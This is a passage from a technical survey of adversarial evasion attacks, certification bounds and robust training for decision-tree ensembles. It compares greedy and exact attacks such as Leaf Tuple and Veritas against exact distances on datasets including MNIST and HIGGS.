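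For deeper trees, the training method can supply the missing independence. Calzavara and colleagues do this in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* by keeping different trees' thresholds on the same feature far apart. Suppose ε is 0.05 and these thresholds are always more than 0.1 apart. An adversary can move a feature only within a range 0.1 wide, which can contain thresholds from only one tree. Moving a feature can then change the path through at most one tree, so under ℓ∞ checking the leaves of each tree separately gives the exact worst total. The lending ensemble breaks this rule because its two thresholds on credit history are only 0.05 apart. The rule also limits the choice of splits, which can reduce accuracy, and it guarantees a fast exact attack only up to the radius chosen for training.

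Restricting trees to binary inputs and votes helps less. Zhang and colleagues mention an integer program for this case that is about four times faster than the general one.

### Lower bounds from grouping trees

A certificate may be quick to compute even when the exact attack is too slow. Andriushchenko and Hein use the simplest certificate for boosted trees. They find the most harmful leaf reachable within the radius in each tree separately and add up the leaf values. If this total does not flip the prediction, no perturbation within the radius can.

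The calculation needs only one pass through each tree's leaves, but it ignores conflicts between trees. For the loan applicant, it certifies a radius of 0.1, although r* is 0.3, because at 0.1 it counts the impossible pair a₂ and b₂ as reachable. Andriushchenko and Hein limit this gap by training the ensemble to optimize the bound directly. They report robust test errors of 12.5% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 23.2% on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1.

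Chen and colleagues tighten the bound by taking some of the conflicts into account:

1. Keep only the leaves within the chosen radius.
2. Divide the trees into small groups, for example pairs.
3. In each group, list the combinations of leaves whose boxes overlap. Each one has a box and a total, so the method can treat it as a leaf of one larger tree.
4. Add up the highest total from each group (when the adversary wants a positive total). If the sum is still negative, the radius is certified.
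5. To tighten the bound, merge the groups into larger ones and repeat.

A binary search over the radius then gives the certified distance for each input. Merging the applicant's two trees leaves the five possible combinations. The highest total within any radius below 0.3 is −0.5, so the certified radius rises from 0.1 to the true 0.3. Merging all the trees always gives the exact answer, but the lists can grow exponentially, so the method normally stops after a few levels.

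Stopping early often still gives a bound close to the exact distance. The average certified distance was between 66% and 100% of the exact one on nine ordinary boosted models, and between 70% and 100% on nine robustly trained models. For the robust HIGGS model, merging groups of four trees once gave a certified distance of 0.0063 in 1.41 seconds per input. The integer program gave 0.0084 in 59 minutes, though on fewer inputs.

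These results are all for ℓ∞. Wang and colleagues extended the method to other distances, and Zhang and colleagues list its bounds next to exact values. In each cell of this table for ordinary boosted models, the certified distance comes first and the exact one second:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.220 / 0.222 | 0.277 / 0.280 | 0.367 / 0.372 |
| diabetes | 0.047 / 0.056 | 0.058 / 0.073 | 0.095 / 0.126 |
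| MNIST, 2s and 6s only | 0.053 / 0.065 | 0.058 / 0.183 | 0.057 / 0.568 |
| MNIST | 0.011 / 0.014 | 0.013 / 0.043 | 0.013 / 0.207 |

On the digit models, the ℓ1 certificates are at most a tenth of the exact distance, probably because the bound lets each group of trees use the whole budget. This is harmless under ℓ∞, where changing one feature doesn't limit how much another can change. Under ℓ1, however, the changes add up. If one group needs a change of 0.01 in one pixel and another group needs 0.01 in a different pixel, a real adversary needs a budget of 0.02, but the bound allows both changes within a budget of 0.01.

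The ℓ1 certificates for digits are also barely larger than the ℓ∞ ones. A change's ℓ1 size is never smaller than its ℓ∞ size, so an ℓ∞ certificate of 0.011 already guarantees an ℓ1 radius of 0.011. The specialised calculation raises that radius only to 0.013 on MNIST. A low ℓ1 certificate for a large ensemble is therefore weak evidence that the model is fragile.

### Searches that tighten both bounds

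In *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) set out to fix practical drawbacks of grouping. Each round of merging is a large step that takes far more computation than the one before, so the method often stalls after a few rounds. Much of that computation does not improve the bound, and the method produces an actual altered input only if it runs to the end.

The Veritas algorithm builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time. It scores each partial combination by adding the values of the leaves chosen so far to the highest value available in each remaining tree, considering only leaves that overlap all the chosen ones. It always extends the partial combination with the highest score. Because the score never underestimates the total a partial combination can reach, the first complete combination to have the highest score is the true maximum.

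Take the loan applicant at a radius of 0.2, which puts a₃ out of reach. Before the search chooses any leaf, the optimistic total is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. It then tries both remaining leaves of tree 1:

| Leaf chosen | Its value | Best compatible leaf in tree 2 | Optimistic total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −2 | b₂, worth 1.5 | −0.5 |
| a₂ | 1 | b₃, worth −2 | −1 |

After this single step, no combination can total more than −0.5, so the applicant is safe at a radius of 0.2.

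On a large ensemble, the search may run out of time, but the highest score on its list is an upper limit on the maximum total. To find real inputs sooner, Devos and colleagues multiply the optimistic estimate by a weight below 1, which favours combinations closer to complete. A complete combination corresponds to a real input, so its total is a lower limit on the maximum. The algorithm then raises the weight step by step, reusing its earlier work, and the two limits move closer together.

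These limits apply to the model's output at a fixed radius. If the upper limit is below zero, the radius is certified. If the search has found an input with a positive total, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, the result at that radius is inconclusive. Repeating the search at different radii gives a lower and an upper bound on r*. Devos and colleagues report that Veritas finds exact solutions more often than earlier methods, gives tighter bounds when it does not, and runs orders of magnitude faster.

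For models with more than two classes, Chen and colleagues compare the correct class with each of the others in turn and keep the smallest distance, so a ten-class model takes nine runs per input. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Devos, Cascioli and Davis on verifying multi-class ensembles.

Some newer research measures robustness over a whole region of inputs instead of finding r* for one input at a time. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) introduces one such method, BoxQTE. Its results describe the model as a whole, so they cannot replace the per-input distances needed to check a greedy attack.

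## Greedy attacks on tree ensembles and their measured error

The exact attack on the HIGGS model takes 52 minutes per input, which is too slow for routine testing. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) points out that faster attacks, unlike integer programming, might miss the worst case. Zhang and colleagues designed a greedy attack, the Leaf Tuple attack, and compared the distances it found with the exact ones on 28 models.

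### Working backwards from a successful attack

The greedy searches in the earlier sections start at the original input and search for a change that flips the prediction. The Leaf Tuple attack starts from a changed input that already fools the model and moves it closer to the original. It therefore always returns a successful attack, and its only possible error is missing a closer one.

A leaf tuple is the list of leaves that an input reaches, one per tree. The attack works as follows:

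1. Find a changed input that fools the model and note its leaf tuple.
2. List the possible tuples that differ from it in one tree's leaf.
3. Discard any that restore the original prediction.
4. Move to the remaining tuple whose box is closest to the original input.
5. Repeat until none of the remaining tuples is closer than the current one.

Two variations on the lender's two-tree ensemble show how this can succeed or fail. The first raises the value of leaf a₂ from 1 to 2.5, and the second keeps a₂ at 1 but raises b₂ from 1.5 to 2.5. In both, the applicant still has an income of 0.4 and a credit history of 0.2, and a positive total means approval.

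| Leaves | ℓ∞ distance | Total with a₂ raised | Total with b₂ raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ and b₁ | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| a₁ and b₃ | 0.05 | −4 | −4 |
| a₁ and b₂ | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| a₂ and b₃ | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| a₃ and b₃ | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

The true distance to approval is 0.1 in both cases. Suppose the attack starts from an income of 0.9 and a credit history of 0.6, which lead to a₃ and b₃. With a₂ raised, swapping a₃ for a₂ keeps the approval and cuts the distance from 0.3 to the true value of 0.1.

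With b₂ raised, the attack can't make any move. Swapping a₃ for a₁ or a₂ gets the applicant rejected again, and no applicant can be in both a₃ and b₂ because they require conflicting credit histories. Reaching a₁ and b₂ requires changing leaves in both trees at once, which the attack can't do, so it stops and returns 0.3, three times the true distance.

### Which trees need checking

The MNIST model has up to 400 relevant trees of depth eight, which together have up to 102,400 leaves. Trying every leaf at every step would be slow, but most swaps can't shorten the distance.

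At each step, the changed input is the point in its box nearest the original. Any feature that still differs from its original value is at an edge of the box set by at least one tree's leaf. Moving closer to the original means crossing one of these edges and leaving the leaf that sets it. The attack can therefore ignore every tree whose leaf sets none of these edges. In the lending example, the nearest point in both a₃ and b₃ has an income of 0.7 and a credit history of 0.3. Leaf a₃ sets both edges, so the attack only needs to check tree 1.

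Within each tree it checks, the attack considers only leaves that overlap the region shared by all the other trees' current leaves. That region is usually small. On MNIST, about 125 trees set an edge at a typical step, and the attack had about 368 tuples to consider, compared with only 24 on HIGGS. The attack computes each new total by subtracting the old leaf's value and adding the new one's, so Zhang and colleagues estimate that each step takes about as much work as running the model once. The attack took about 159 steps on MNIST and 107 on HIGGS.

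### What the convergence theorem guarantees

When the attack stops, every single swap that would bring the input closer to the original also restores the original prediction. Zhang and colleagues prove that combining several of these swaps would restore it too, because each is enough on its own and their effects on the total add up.

The theorem doesn't cover leaves outside that set. A swap that leaves the distance unchanged or lengthens it may move the total in the adversary's favour and so allow another swap that shortens the distance. Some leaves, like b₂ in the example, become available only after another tree's leaf has changed. The theorem also doesn't bound how far the reported distance can exceed r*.

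Zhang and colleagues compared the attack's final tuples with the exact ones to estimate how many trees it would need to change at once to reach the exact answer. On HIGGS, the two tuples differed in 23 of the 300 trees for the median input. The researchers estimate that a search able to change eight trees at a time could reach the exact answer for about half the inputs, in roughly three more steps. They already knew the exact answer when they found these routes, so a greedy search without it might not choose them.

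### Random starts and random escapes

To reduce the risk of getting stuck, the attack runs from 20 starting points and keeps the shortest distance it finds. It creates each starting point by adding random Gaussian noise to all the features of the original input, trying again until the model makes a mistake. It then uses a binary search along the line between that point and the original input to move the starting point closer to the input.

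This would almost certainly solve the lending example with b₂ raised, because a little over half of the successful random starts land in a₁ and b₂, and the attack needs only one that does. But a model with hundreds of features has many more places where the attack can get stuck, and no number of random starts guarantees finding the exact distance.

When the attack finds no closer tuple, it runs an escape step that gives each feature a 10% chance of moving to a random nearby value. If one of 300 such attempts produces a closer input that the model still misclassifies, the search continues from there.

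The attack departs from the simple procedure in two other ways. First, it allows a step that changes several leaves at once, as long as crossing a single threshold causes all the changes. Such steps occur because pixels take only 256 values, so many trees share the same threshold. Second, it tries the feature with the largest change first and accepts an improvement there without checking the other features, so it does not always take the best available step.

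### How the permitted steps change the answer

Zhang and colleagues measured what happens when the attack can take other kinds of step. One version changes a single feature at a time, moving it just past the edge of the current box. A much slower version, the full leaf search, tries to move the input into every leaf of every tree and lets the other trees' leaves change as a result. These are average ℓ2 distances over 500 inputs, with the time per input:

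| Steps allowed | MNIST | Time | Fashion-MNIST | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 0.229 | 0.069 s | 0.181 | 0.061 s |
| One leaf at a time | 0.108 | 0.105 s | 0.096 | 0.224 s |
| Full leaf search | 0.081 | 2.37 s | 0.080 | 3.93 s |
| One leaf at a time, with random escape | 0.072 | 0.243 s | 0.073 | 0.400 s |
| Exact attack | 0.043 | 32.5 s | 0.049 | 49.3 s |

On the same MNIST model, a greedy attack can overstate the average distance by a factor of 5.3 or 1.7, depending on the steps it is allowed to take. Two papers that both use "a greedy attack" could therefore report very different distances for the same model.

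The full leaf search would solve the lending example with b₂ raised, even from the bad starting point, because moving the applicant into b₂ lowers the credit history to 0.2, which also moves tree 1 from a₃ to a₁. But on both image datasets, the random escape gives a shorter distance than the full leaf search in about a tenth of the time. The choice of steps matters much less on HIGGS, where the first three methods in the table give 0.011, 0.009 and 0.008.

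### Four other approximate attacks

Zhang and colleagues also ran four existing attacks, none of them greedy in the strict sense.

SignOPT (a later attack by Cheng and colleagues) and HopSkipJump (HSJA) are black-box attacks. They start from an input that fools the model and follow the decision boundary towards the original input, running the model 100 times or more per step to estimate the best direction. An ensemble's boundary has many corners, and the attack can get stuck at one if every small move along the boundary takes it further from the original.

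Cube, by Andriushchenko and Hein, picks a few features at random, pushes them to the limit of the permitted ℓ∞ change, and keeps the result if it weakens the correct prediction. RBA-Appr, from *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, searches only the boxes that contain training examples of another class, so it misses the nearest successful change whenever that change leads to a box with no training example.

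These are the average ℓ∞ distances on four ordinary boosted models:

| Dataset | Exact | Leaf Tuple | Cube | HSJA | SignOPT | RBA-Appr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.530 | 0.256 | 0.258 | 0.247 |
| diabetes | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.083 | 0.113 |
| MNIST | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.117 | 0.195 | 0.983 |
| HIGGS | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.099 |

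The Leaf Tuple attack is the most accurate on all four datasets, but the order of the others varies. Cube is second best on MNIST and worst on breast-cancer, while RBA-Appr is worst on MNIST and second best on breast-cancer. On MNIST, RBA-Appr finds a distance about 70 times too long, which is nearly the whole range of a pixel.

### The Leaf Tuple attack against the exact distance

This table gives the results for all nine ordinary boosted models under ℓ∞, in order of error. An asterisk marks an exact average that covers only 50 inputs.

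| Dataset | Exact | Leaf Tuple | Ratio | Leaf Tuple time | Exact time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS* | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1.00 | 0.036 s | 52 min |
| diabetes | 0.056 | 0.059 | 1.05 | 0.002 s | 0.084 s |
| breast-cancer | 0.222 | 0.235 | 1.06 | 0.001 s | 0.013 s |
| ijcnn | 0.031 | 0.033 | 1.06 | 0.007 s | 6.6 s |
| covtype* | 0.028 | 0.032 | 1.14 | 0.038 s | 10 min |
| webspam | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 1.25 | 0.051 s | 27.5 s |
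| MNIST, 2s and 6s only | 0.065 | 0.097 | 1.49 | 0.222 s | 28.7 s |
| MNIST* | 0.014 | 0.029 | 2.07 | 0.237 s | 375 s |
| Fashion-MNIST* | 0.013 | 0.028 | 2.15 | 0.370 s | 15 min |

The attack takes less than half a second on every model. The distance it finds is within 14% of the exact distance on five of them, but more than twice the exact distance on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

The ratios with an asterisk are approximate, since the Leaf Tuple averages cover 500 inputs. Rounding adds to the uncertainty on HIGGS because two averages that both round to 0.004 could differ by almost 29%.

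Zhang and colleagues' ℓ1 results are more reliable for these four datasets because both attacks used the same 50 inputs. The ratio was 1.65 on MNIST, 1.44 on Fashion-MNIST, 1.23 on HIGGS and 1.10 on covtype. Comparing different inputs therefore does not fully explain the large error on the image datasets. The apparently perfect result on HIGGS does not hold for ℓ1.

Even a reliable ratio describes only the average. A ratio of 1.06 could mean an error of about 6% on every input, or no error on most inputs and a very large error on a few.

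### Robustly trained models and random forests

The attack's relative error under ℓ∞ is generally smaller on boosted models trained for robustness, and on random forests. These are the ratios to the exact distance:

| Dataset | Robustly trained boosted model | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| diabetes | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| ijcnn | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| covtype | 1.04 | 1.00 |
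| webspam | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, 2s and 6s only | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| MNIST | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| HIGGS | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| bosch | 1.43 | not tested |

For the robust models, the averages for the exact attack cover at most 1,000 inputs, and those for Leaf Tuple cover up to 5,000. Both attacks used 100 inputs on the forests. The largest error is on bosch, a dataset from a Bosch production line.

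With robust training, the ratio of the attack's distance to the true distance on MNIST falls from 2.07 to 1.07 because the true distance rises from 0.014 to 0.270. The attack's absolute error grows slightly, from an overestimate of 0.015 on the ordinary model to 0.020 on the robust one. Fashion-MNIST shows the same pattern, with overestimates of 0.015 and 0.019.

Under ℓ1, robust training worsens even the ratio on the image datasets, from 1.65 to 2.33 on MNIST and from 1.44 to 1.67 on Fashion-MNIST. So a small error under one distance is no evidence of a small error under another, even for the same model.

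The forest results are more consistent. Under ℓ2, the Leaf Tuple and exact averages match to the published precision on six of the nine forests, and the largest error on the other three is 7%.

### Why the error varies

Very small ensembles give the attack few chances to go wrong. On the four-tree breast-cancer model, Zhang and colleagues found that it reached the same leaves as the exact solution on every input they compared, even without the random escape. But the number of trees doesn't explain the other results. The error is 107% on the MNIST model, which has 400 trees, compared with 49% on the 1,000-tree model for 2s and 6s.

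The explanations that follow are conjectures, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

The error in the greedy attack's distance may depend on how closely the thresholds are spaced. The HIGGS model's 300 trees can contain about 76,500 tests on 28 features, or some 2,700 per feature, so if the attack gets stuck, the next box may be only a tiny distance away. This would explain how its final tuple can differ from the exact one in 23 trees while the distance is nearly right. The MNIST model has up to 130 tests per pixel, so each missed step could add more to the distance.

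Another possible cause is that ℓ∞ counts only the largest change. If 50 pixels have all changed by 0.03, reducing one of those changes leaves the distance at 0.03, so the step appears to make no progress. The attack uses ℓ2 to break such ties, but this may not always be enough. This explanation fits the MNIST forest, which has an error of 11% under ℓ∞ and no visible error under ℓ2, but not the robust boosted model, which has an error of 7% under ℓ∞ and 39% under ℓ2.

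Random forests may be easier to attack greedily because their trees are trained separately. Boosting trains each tree to correct the errors of the ones before it, so crossing a threshold may help the adversary in one tree and hurt in another. A search that changes one tree's output at a time would handle these conflicts badly. Exact attacks also ran much faster on the forests, which is consistent with weaker interactions between trees but doesn't prove that they are weaker.

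### Later attacks and what they miss

Most attacks start from scratch on each input, even though a test set can contain thousands. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, noticed that successful attacks on the same ensemble mostly change the same features. Across 10,000 exact attacks on an MNIST model, fewer than 10% of the pixels were each changed in more than 5% of the attacks.

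Their method identifies these features from the first few hundred attacks. It then fixes the other features at their original values, removes every branch that the input can no longer reach, and runs an exact or approximate attack on the smaller trees that remain. Any adversarial change it finds also works against the full ensemble, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists, because a successful attack might need to change one of the fixed features.

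Cascioli and colleagues measured these misses on ten datasets, with three kinds of ensemble and two underlying attacks. The restricted search wrongly returned "no successful change exists" for 7.5% of inputs on average and 17.1% in the worst case. It also timed out on some inputs, and its overall success rate averaged 90%. It ran about nine times as fast as the full search.

On a boosted model for covtype, the full exact attack succeeded on nearly every input at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The restricted version failed on 11.3% of inputs, so a tester who relied on it would have overestimated how many inputs were robust.

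Running the full attack whenever the restricted attack fails removes these misses, and the combination was still about four times as fast on average. But this corrects only the yes/no answer at a fixed radius, because the full attack never runs when the restricted attack succeeds, even though it might have found a smaller change.

The effect on distances can be large. For a boosted MNIST model, an earlier version of the paper by Cascioli and colleagues gives an exact average distance of 0.008, compared with 0.030 from the restricted search and 0.029 from the combination. Both used the exact integer program on the trees they searched, but its answer is exact only if it can change every feature that the adversary can.

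Veritas, the search by Devos and colleagues that tightens both bounds, can also be used as an attack. Cascioli and colleagues report that on boosted models it had the same success rate as the Leaf Tuple attack and was 25 to 60 times faster. For 10,000 MNIST inputs, Veritas took 0.8 minutes and Leaf Tuple took 48.

That comparison measures whether attacks succeed within a fixed radius, not how small their changes are. In these experiments, Veritas searched for the most confident wrong prediction within the radius, without minimising the change. In the earlier version of the paper, Veritas's changes to MNIST inputs averaged 0.291 with a limit of 0.3, about 36 times the exact distance. Veritas can also minimise the distance directly, but the researchers did not use it that way.

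Newer attack results that include an exact distance are hard to find. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tests tree ensembles for cybersecurity with the black-box attacks Square Attack, ZOO and HopSkipJump. It reports that retraining a boosted network-intrusion model on examples from Square Attack raised the model's robustness score by 0.075 under Square Attack, 0.045 under ZOO and 0.081 under HopSkipJump. The measured benefit of retraining therefore depends on the attack used, and none of the three is guaranteed to find the worst change.

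## How the choice of attack changes comparisons between models

Researchers often attack tree ensembles to compare them, for instance to measure how much a new training method improves robustness. An attack that overstates every distance can still give a correct comparison if it overstates them by the same factor on both models, but in the published results that factor varies a lot.

### When the errors cancel

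Let an attack's error factor be the distance it measures divided by the true distance. Then:

measured improvement = true improvement × (error factor on the defended model ÷ error factor on the undefended model)

If an attack reports twice the true minimum distance for every input on both models, the ratio between the models' distances is unaffected, so the measured improvement is correct. But if it doubles the distances only on the undefended model and is exact on the defended one, the measured improvement is half the true ratio.

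Robust accuracy is more sensitive to errors in the distances, because it compares them with a fixed radius. Suppose an attack doubles every distance for the two made-up models from the first section, which are 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.35 for Model 1, and 0, 0.12, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.13 for Model 2.

| | True average | Measured average | True robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 | Measured robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
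|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 20% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0% | 80% |

The averages are still equal, as they should be, but the attack ranks Model 2 far above Model 1 at a radius where Model 2 is not robust on any input. When an attack doubles every distance, the robust accuracy it gives at 0.2 is the true robust accuracy at 0.1, so it ranks two models incorrectly at 0.2 if their true order there differs from their order at 0.1.

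### How much robust training helps on MNIST

The tables that Zhang and colleagues published give average ℓ∞ distances for an ordinary boosted model and a robustly trained one, under an exact attack and five approximate ones. Dividing the second distance by the first gives the improvement that each attack would lead a reader to believe in:

| Attack | Ordinary model | Robustly trained model | Apparent improvement |
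|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (MILP) | 0.014 | 0.270 | 19 times |
| Leaf Tuple (greedy) | 0.029 | 0.290 | 10 times |
| Cube | 0.056 | 0.296 | 5.3 times |
| HSJA | 0.117 | 0.389 | 3.3 times |
| SignOPT | 0.195 | 0.513 | 2.6 times |
| RBA-Appr | 0.983 | 0.690 | 0.7 times |

Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the ordinary model, where the Leaf Tuple and Cube distances are two and four times the exact one. On the robust model, both are within 10% of the exact distance. This is partly because the robust model leaves less room for error. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attack that stays in that range cannot give an average distance above 1, which is about 71 times the exact average on the ordinary model but only 3.7 times on the robust one.

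RBA-Appr finds a distance close to the limit on the ordinary model, which reverses the ranking of the models and makes robust training look harmful. This attack searches only boxes that contain a training image of another digit. Images of two different digits nearly always have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other, so the ℓ∞ distance to such a box is close to 1 unless the box is large. Robust training may create larger boxes, whose edges come closer to the original image, but nobody seems to have tested this.

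The improvement figures are calculated from rounded averages over unequal samples. With rounding alone, the 19 could be anything from 18.6 to 20. A second table in the same paper uses equal samples for the two models and shows a 20-fold improvement under the exact attack (50 inputs per model) and a 10-fold improvement under Leaf Tuple (500 per model). So the large gap between the two attacks is not due to the sampling.

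On ijcnn, though, the two tables give opposite results for whether robust training helped. The exact distance for the ordinary model is 0.031. For the robust model, it is 0.022 in the main table, a 29% decrease, and 0.036 in the table with equal samples, a 16% increase. The increase is more believable, because Chen and colleagues measured a 19% increase with the exact attack. Unequal samples may not be the only cause of the discrepancy. The diabetes test set has only 154 inputs, so both tables should cover all of them, yet they list 0.112 and 0.121 for the same robust model.

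When the exact attack takes too long to run, a researcher can still find lower and upper bounds on the improvement by combining an attack with a certificate. On MNIST, the certified distance is 0.011 for the ordinary model and 0.255 for the robust one, and the Leaf Tuple distances for the same number of inputs are 0.029 and 0.298. The true improvement is therefore at least 0.255 ÷ 0.029, or 8.8 times, and at most 0.298 ÷ 0.011, or 27 times. This range is wide, but its lower end is a guaranteed improvement on those inputs, unlike any ratio of two attack distances.

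### Most weak attacks understated the defence

The same calculation for five other datasets gives these improvements:

| Dataset | Exact | Leaf Tuple | Cube | SignOPT | RBA-Appr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| covtype | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| diabetes | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| MNIST, 2s and 6s only | 4.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.8 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

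With one exception, every approximate attack makes robust training look less useful than it is. The error is largest on the image datasets, so the choice of attack also affects conclusions about where robust training works best. Under the exact attack, it helps much more on the 2s and 6s than on breast-cancer, whereas under SignOPT it appears to help more on breast-cancer.

Chen and colleagues had already published such a discrepancy when they introduced their training method. For five two-class datasets, they measured the improvement with both an exact attack and the black-box attack of Cheng and colleagues:

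| Dataset | Black-box attack | Exact attack |
|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 1.91 | 2.02 |
| diabetes | 2.32 | 2.42 |
| ijcnn | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| cod-rna | 1.16 | 1.59 |
| MNIST, 2s and 6s only | 2.42 | 4.92 |

The black-box attack understates the improvement on all five datasets, by a factor of two on the digits. For the full MNIST dataset, the paper reports only the black-box figure, a 5.18-times improvement, because its exact attack handled only two classes. Later exact measurements suggest that the paper understated how much its method improves robustness.

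Single trees show the same pattern. On breast-cancer, the greedy search by Papernot and colleagues gives a 1.4-fold improvement, while the exact attack gives a 2.7-fold improvement. On diabetes, the figures are 1.9 and 3.4. On ionosphere, they are nearly equal, at 3.6 and 3.7, because the greedy search's error was small on both trees.

### When a weak attack overstates the defence

The exception in the table of five datasets is Cube on diabetes, which overstates the improvement as 2.9 times when the true figure is 2.0. This happens because Cube attacks the robust model less effectively, with an error factor of 2.1 compared with 1.4 on the ordinary model. The black-box attack overstates the improvement only slightly on the single breast-cancer trees, giving 2.8 times when the exact figure is 2.7.

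A weak attack generally makes a defence look stronger than it is when the defence hinders the attack's search more than it increases the distance to the nearest successful change. Several of the neural-network defences that Chen and colleagues list did this by obscuring the gradient. A tree has no gradient to obscure, but a defence could still hinder a greedy search, for example by ensuring that no single change weakens the prediction even though a pair of changes flips it.

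Retraining on an attack's output may have a similar effect. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, a boosted phishing detector's robustness score rose from 0.372 to 0.755 after retraining on inputs produced by Square Attack. The score was also measured with Square Attack, so some of the gain may be specific to that attack, and only a stronger or exact attack could show how much.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) describes a case where researchers checked the results of SimBA, a black-box attack that queries the model directly, against an exact attack. Under SimBA, a random forest and a boosted model still detected 99.8% and 99.3% of altered malicious network traffic at a radius of 0.5. However, SimBA tries only the two ends of each feature's permitted range, so it could miss a vulnerable interval in the middle, and it changes features one at a time. The researchers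 therefore solved the exact problem as an integer program, which confirmed that both models were robust within the permitted changes.

### Approximate adversaries inside training

Robust training has to find worst-case changes too. At each node, the method of Chen and colleagues chooses the split whose worst-case score is best:

best split = the feature j and threshold η that maximise (the minimum score over all permitted changes)

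Only points within ε of the threshold can cross it. If there are m of them, the adversary has 2ᵐ ways to place them on the two sides. In boosted training, each point has its own effect on the score, so each placement can give a different score. Finding the worst placement is NP-hard in general, and training would have to repeat the search for every candidate split. Chen and colleagues therefore check four placements: every point stays where it is, all m points go left, all m go right, or all m swap sides. They take the lowest of the four scores.

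The lowest of four scores can never be below the lowest of all 2ᵐ. Like a greedy attack, the shortcut can therefore overestimate robustness, making a split look safer than it is.

Suppose a node has ten points of class 0 to the left of a threshold and ten of class 1 to the right, and seven on each side are close enough to cross it. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares, so it is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mix of two classes. A split's gain is how much it reduces the average impurity.

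| Placement | Left side (class 0, class 1) | Right side (class 0, class 1) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stay | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 0.5 |
| All 14 go right | 3, 0 | 7, 10 | 0.088 |
| All 14 go left | 10, 7 | 0, 3 | 0.088 |
| All 14 swap sides | 3, 7 | 7, 3 | 0.08 |
| Five from each side swap | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0 |

The four-case check covers the first four rows and gives the split a worst-case gain of 0.08. The true worst-case gain is 0, because an adversary can make the split useless by swapping only five points from each side. Swapping all of them would leave the left side mostly class 1, making the split informative again. Training with this shortcut would select this split over one with a true worst-case gain of 0.05.

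GROOT, Vos and Verwer's 2020 training method, replaces the four cases with a formula for Gini impurity, which depends only on the number of points from each class on each side. The adversary does most damage when the left side gets the same share of class 0 as of class 1, because the split then carries no information about the class. GROOT calculates the nearest counts that meet this condition, rounds them to whole points and limits them to the points that can actually cross. In the example, it gives five and five directly. The calculation takes the same short time however many points are near the threshold. The result can still fall slightly short of the exact worst case, because limiting the counts after the calculation does not always give the best remaining option.

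Vos and Verwer trained trees of depth four on 14 datasets and used leaf checking to measure robust accuracy at ε = 0.1. GROOT averaged about 77%, the four-case method 75% and ordinary training 56%. GROOT scored higher than the four-case method on seven datasets, lower on two and tied on five. The four-case shortcut may do little harm, since the two methods' averages differ by only about two points, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because GROOT also considers more thresholds and passes the moved points down to the child nodes.

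In their work on attack costs, Chen, Wang and colleagues found a larger difference. They assign the uncertain points one at a time, each to whichever side makes the split worse. Although this search is greedy, it found a placement that made the split worse than the four-case check did in 93% of cases on average. Training against this stronger attack produced more robust models. Over four datasets, the smallest ℓ∞ change needed to fool them was on average 1.25 times as large as with the four-case method for boosted trees, and 1.7 times as large for random forests.

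### Training against the exact adversary

Even a perfect worst-case score for every split would not guarantee the most robust tree, because training still chooses splits one at a time. Vos and Verwer (2022), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, remove both approximations with their method, ROCT. They prove that, when the goal is to minimise the number of errors, the search over all changed inputs can be replaced by counting a training point as an error if any leaf it can reach predicts the wrong class. This builds leaf checking into training, so no separate search for the worst change is needed and a general solver can choose all the splits and leaf labels at once.

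Greedy training can miss the right tree, as in an XOR example where the class depends on whether two features are on the same side of their midpoints. Splitting on either feature alone leaves both sides evenly mixed, so GROOT and another greedy method, TREANT, find no useful first split, while ROCT finds the right tree.

On real data the greedy methods do much better. Vos and Verwer compared GROOT with trees that a solver had proved optimal on the training data. In most cases GROOT's robust accuracy was within 5% of the optimum, and at worst it was about 87% of the optimum. The proofs cover only small trees, mostly up to depth two, so they don't show how far GROOT falls short on deeper ones. On test data from eight datasets, the average robust accuracy of GROOT, TREANT and six versions of ROCT ranged from 69.2% to 73.5%. The best version improved on a tree built by GROOT, and its average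 was at most 4.3 percentage points higher than GROOT's.

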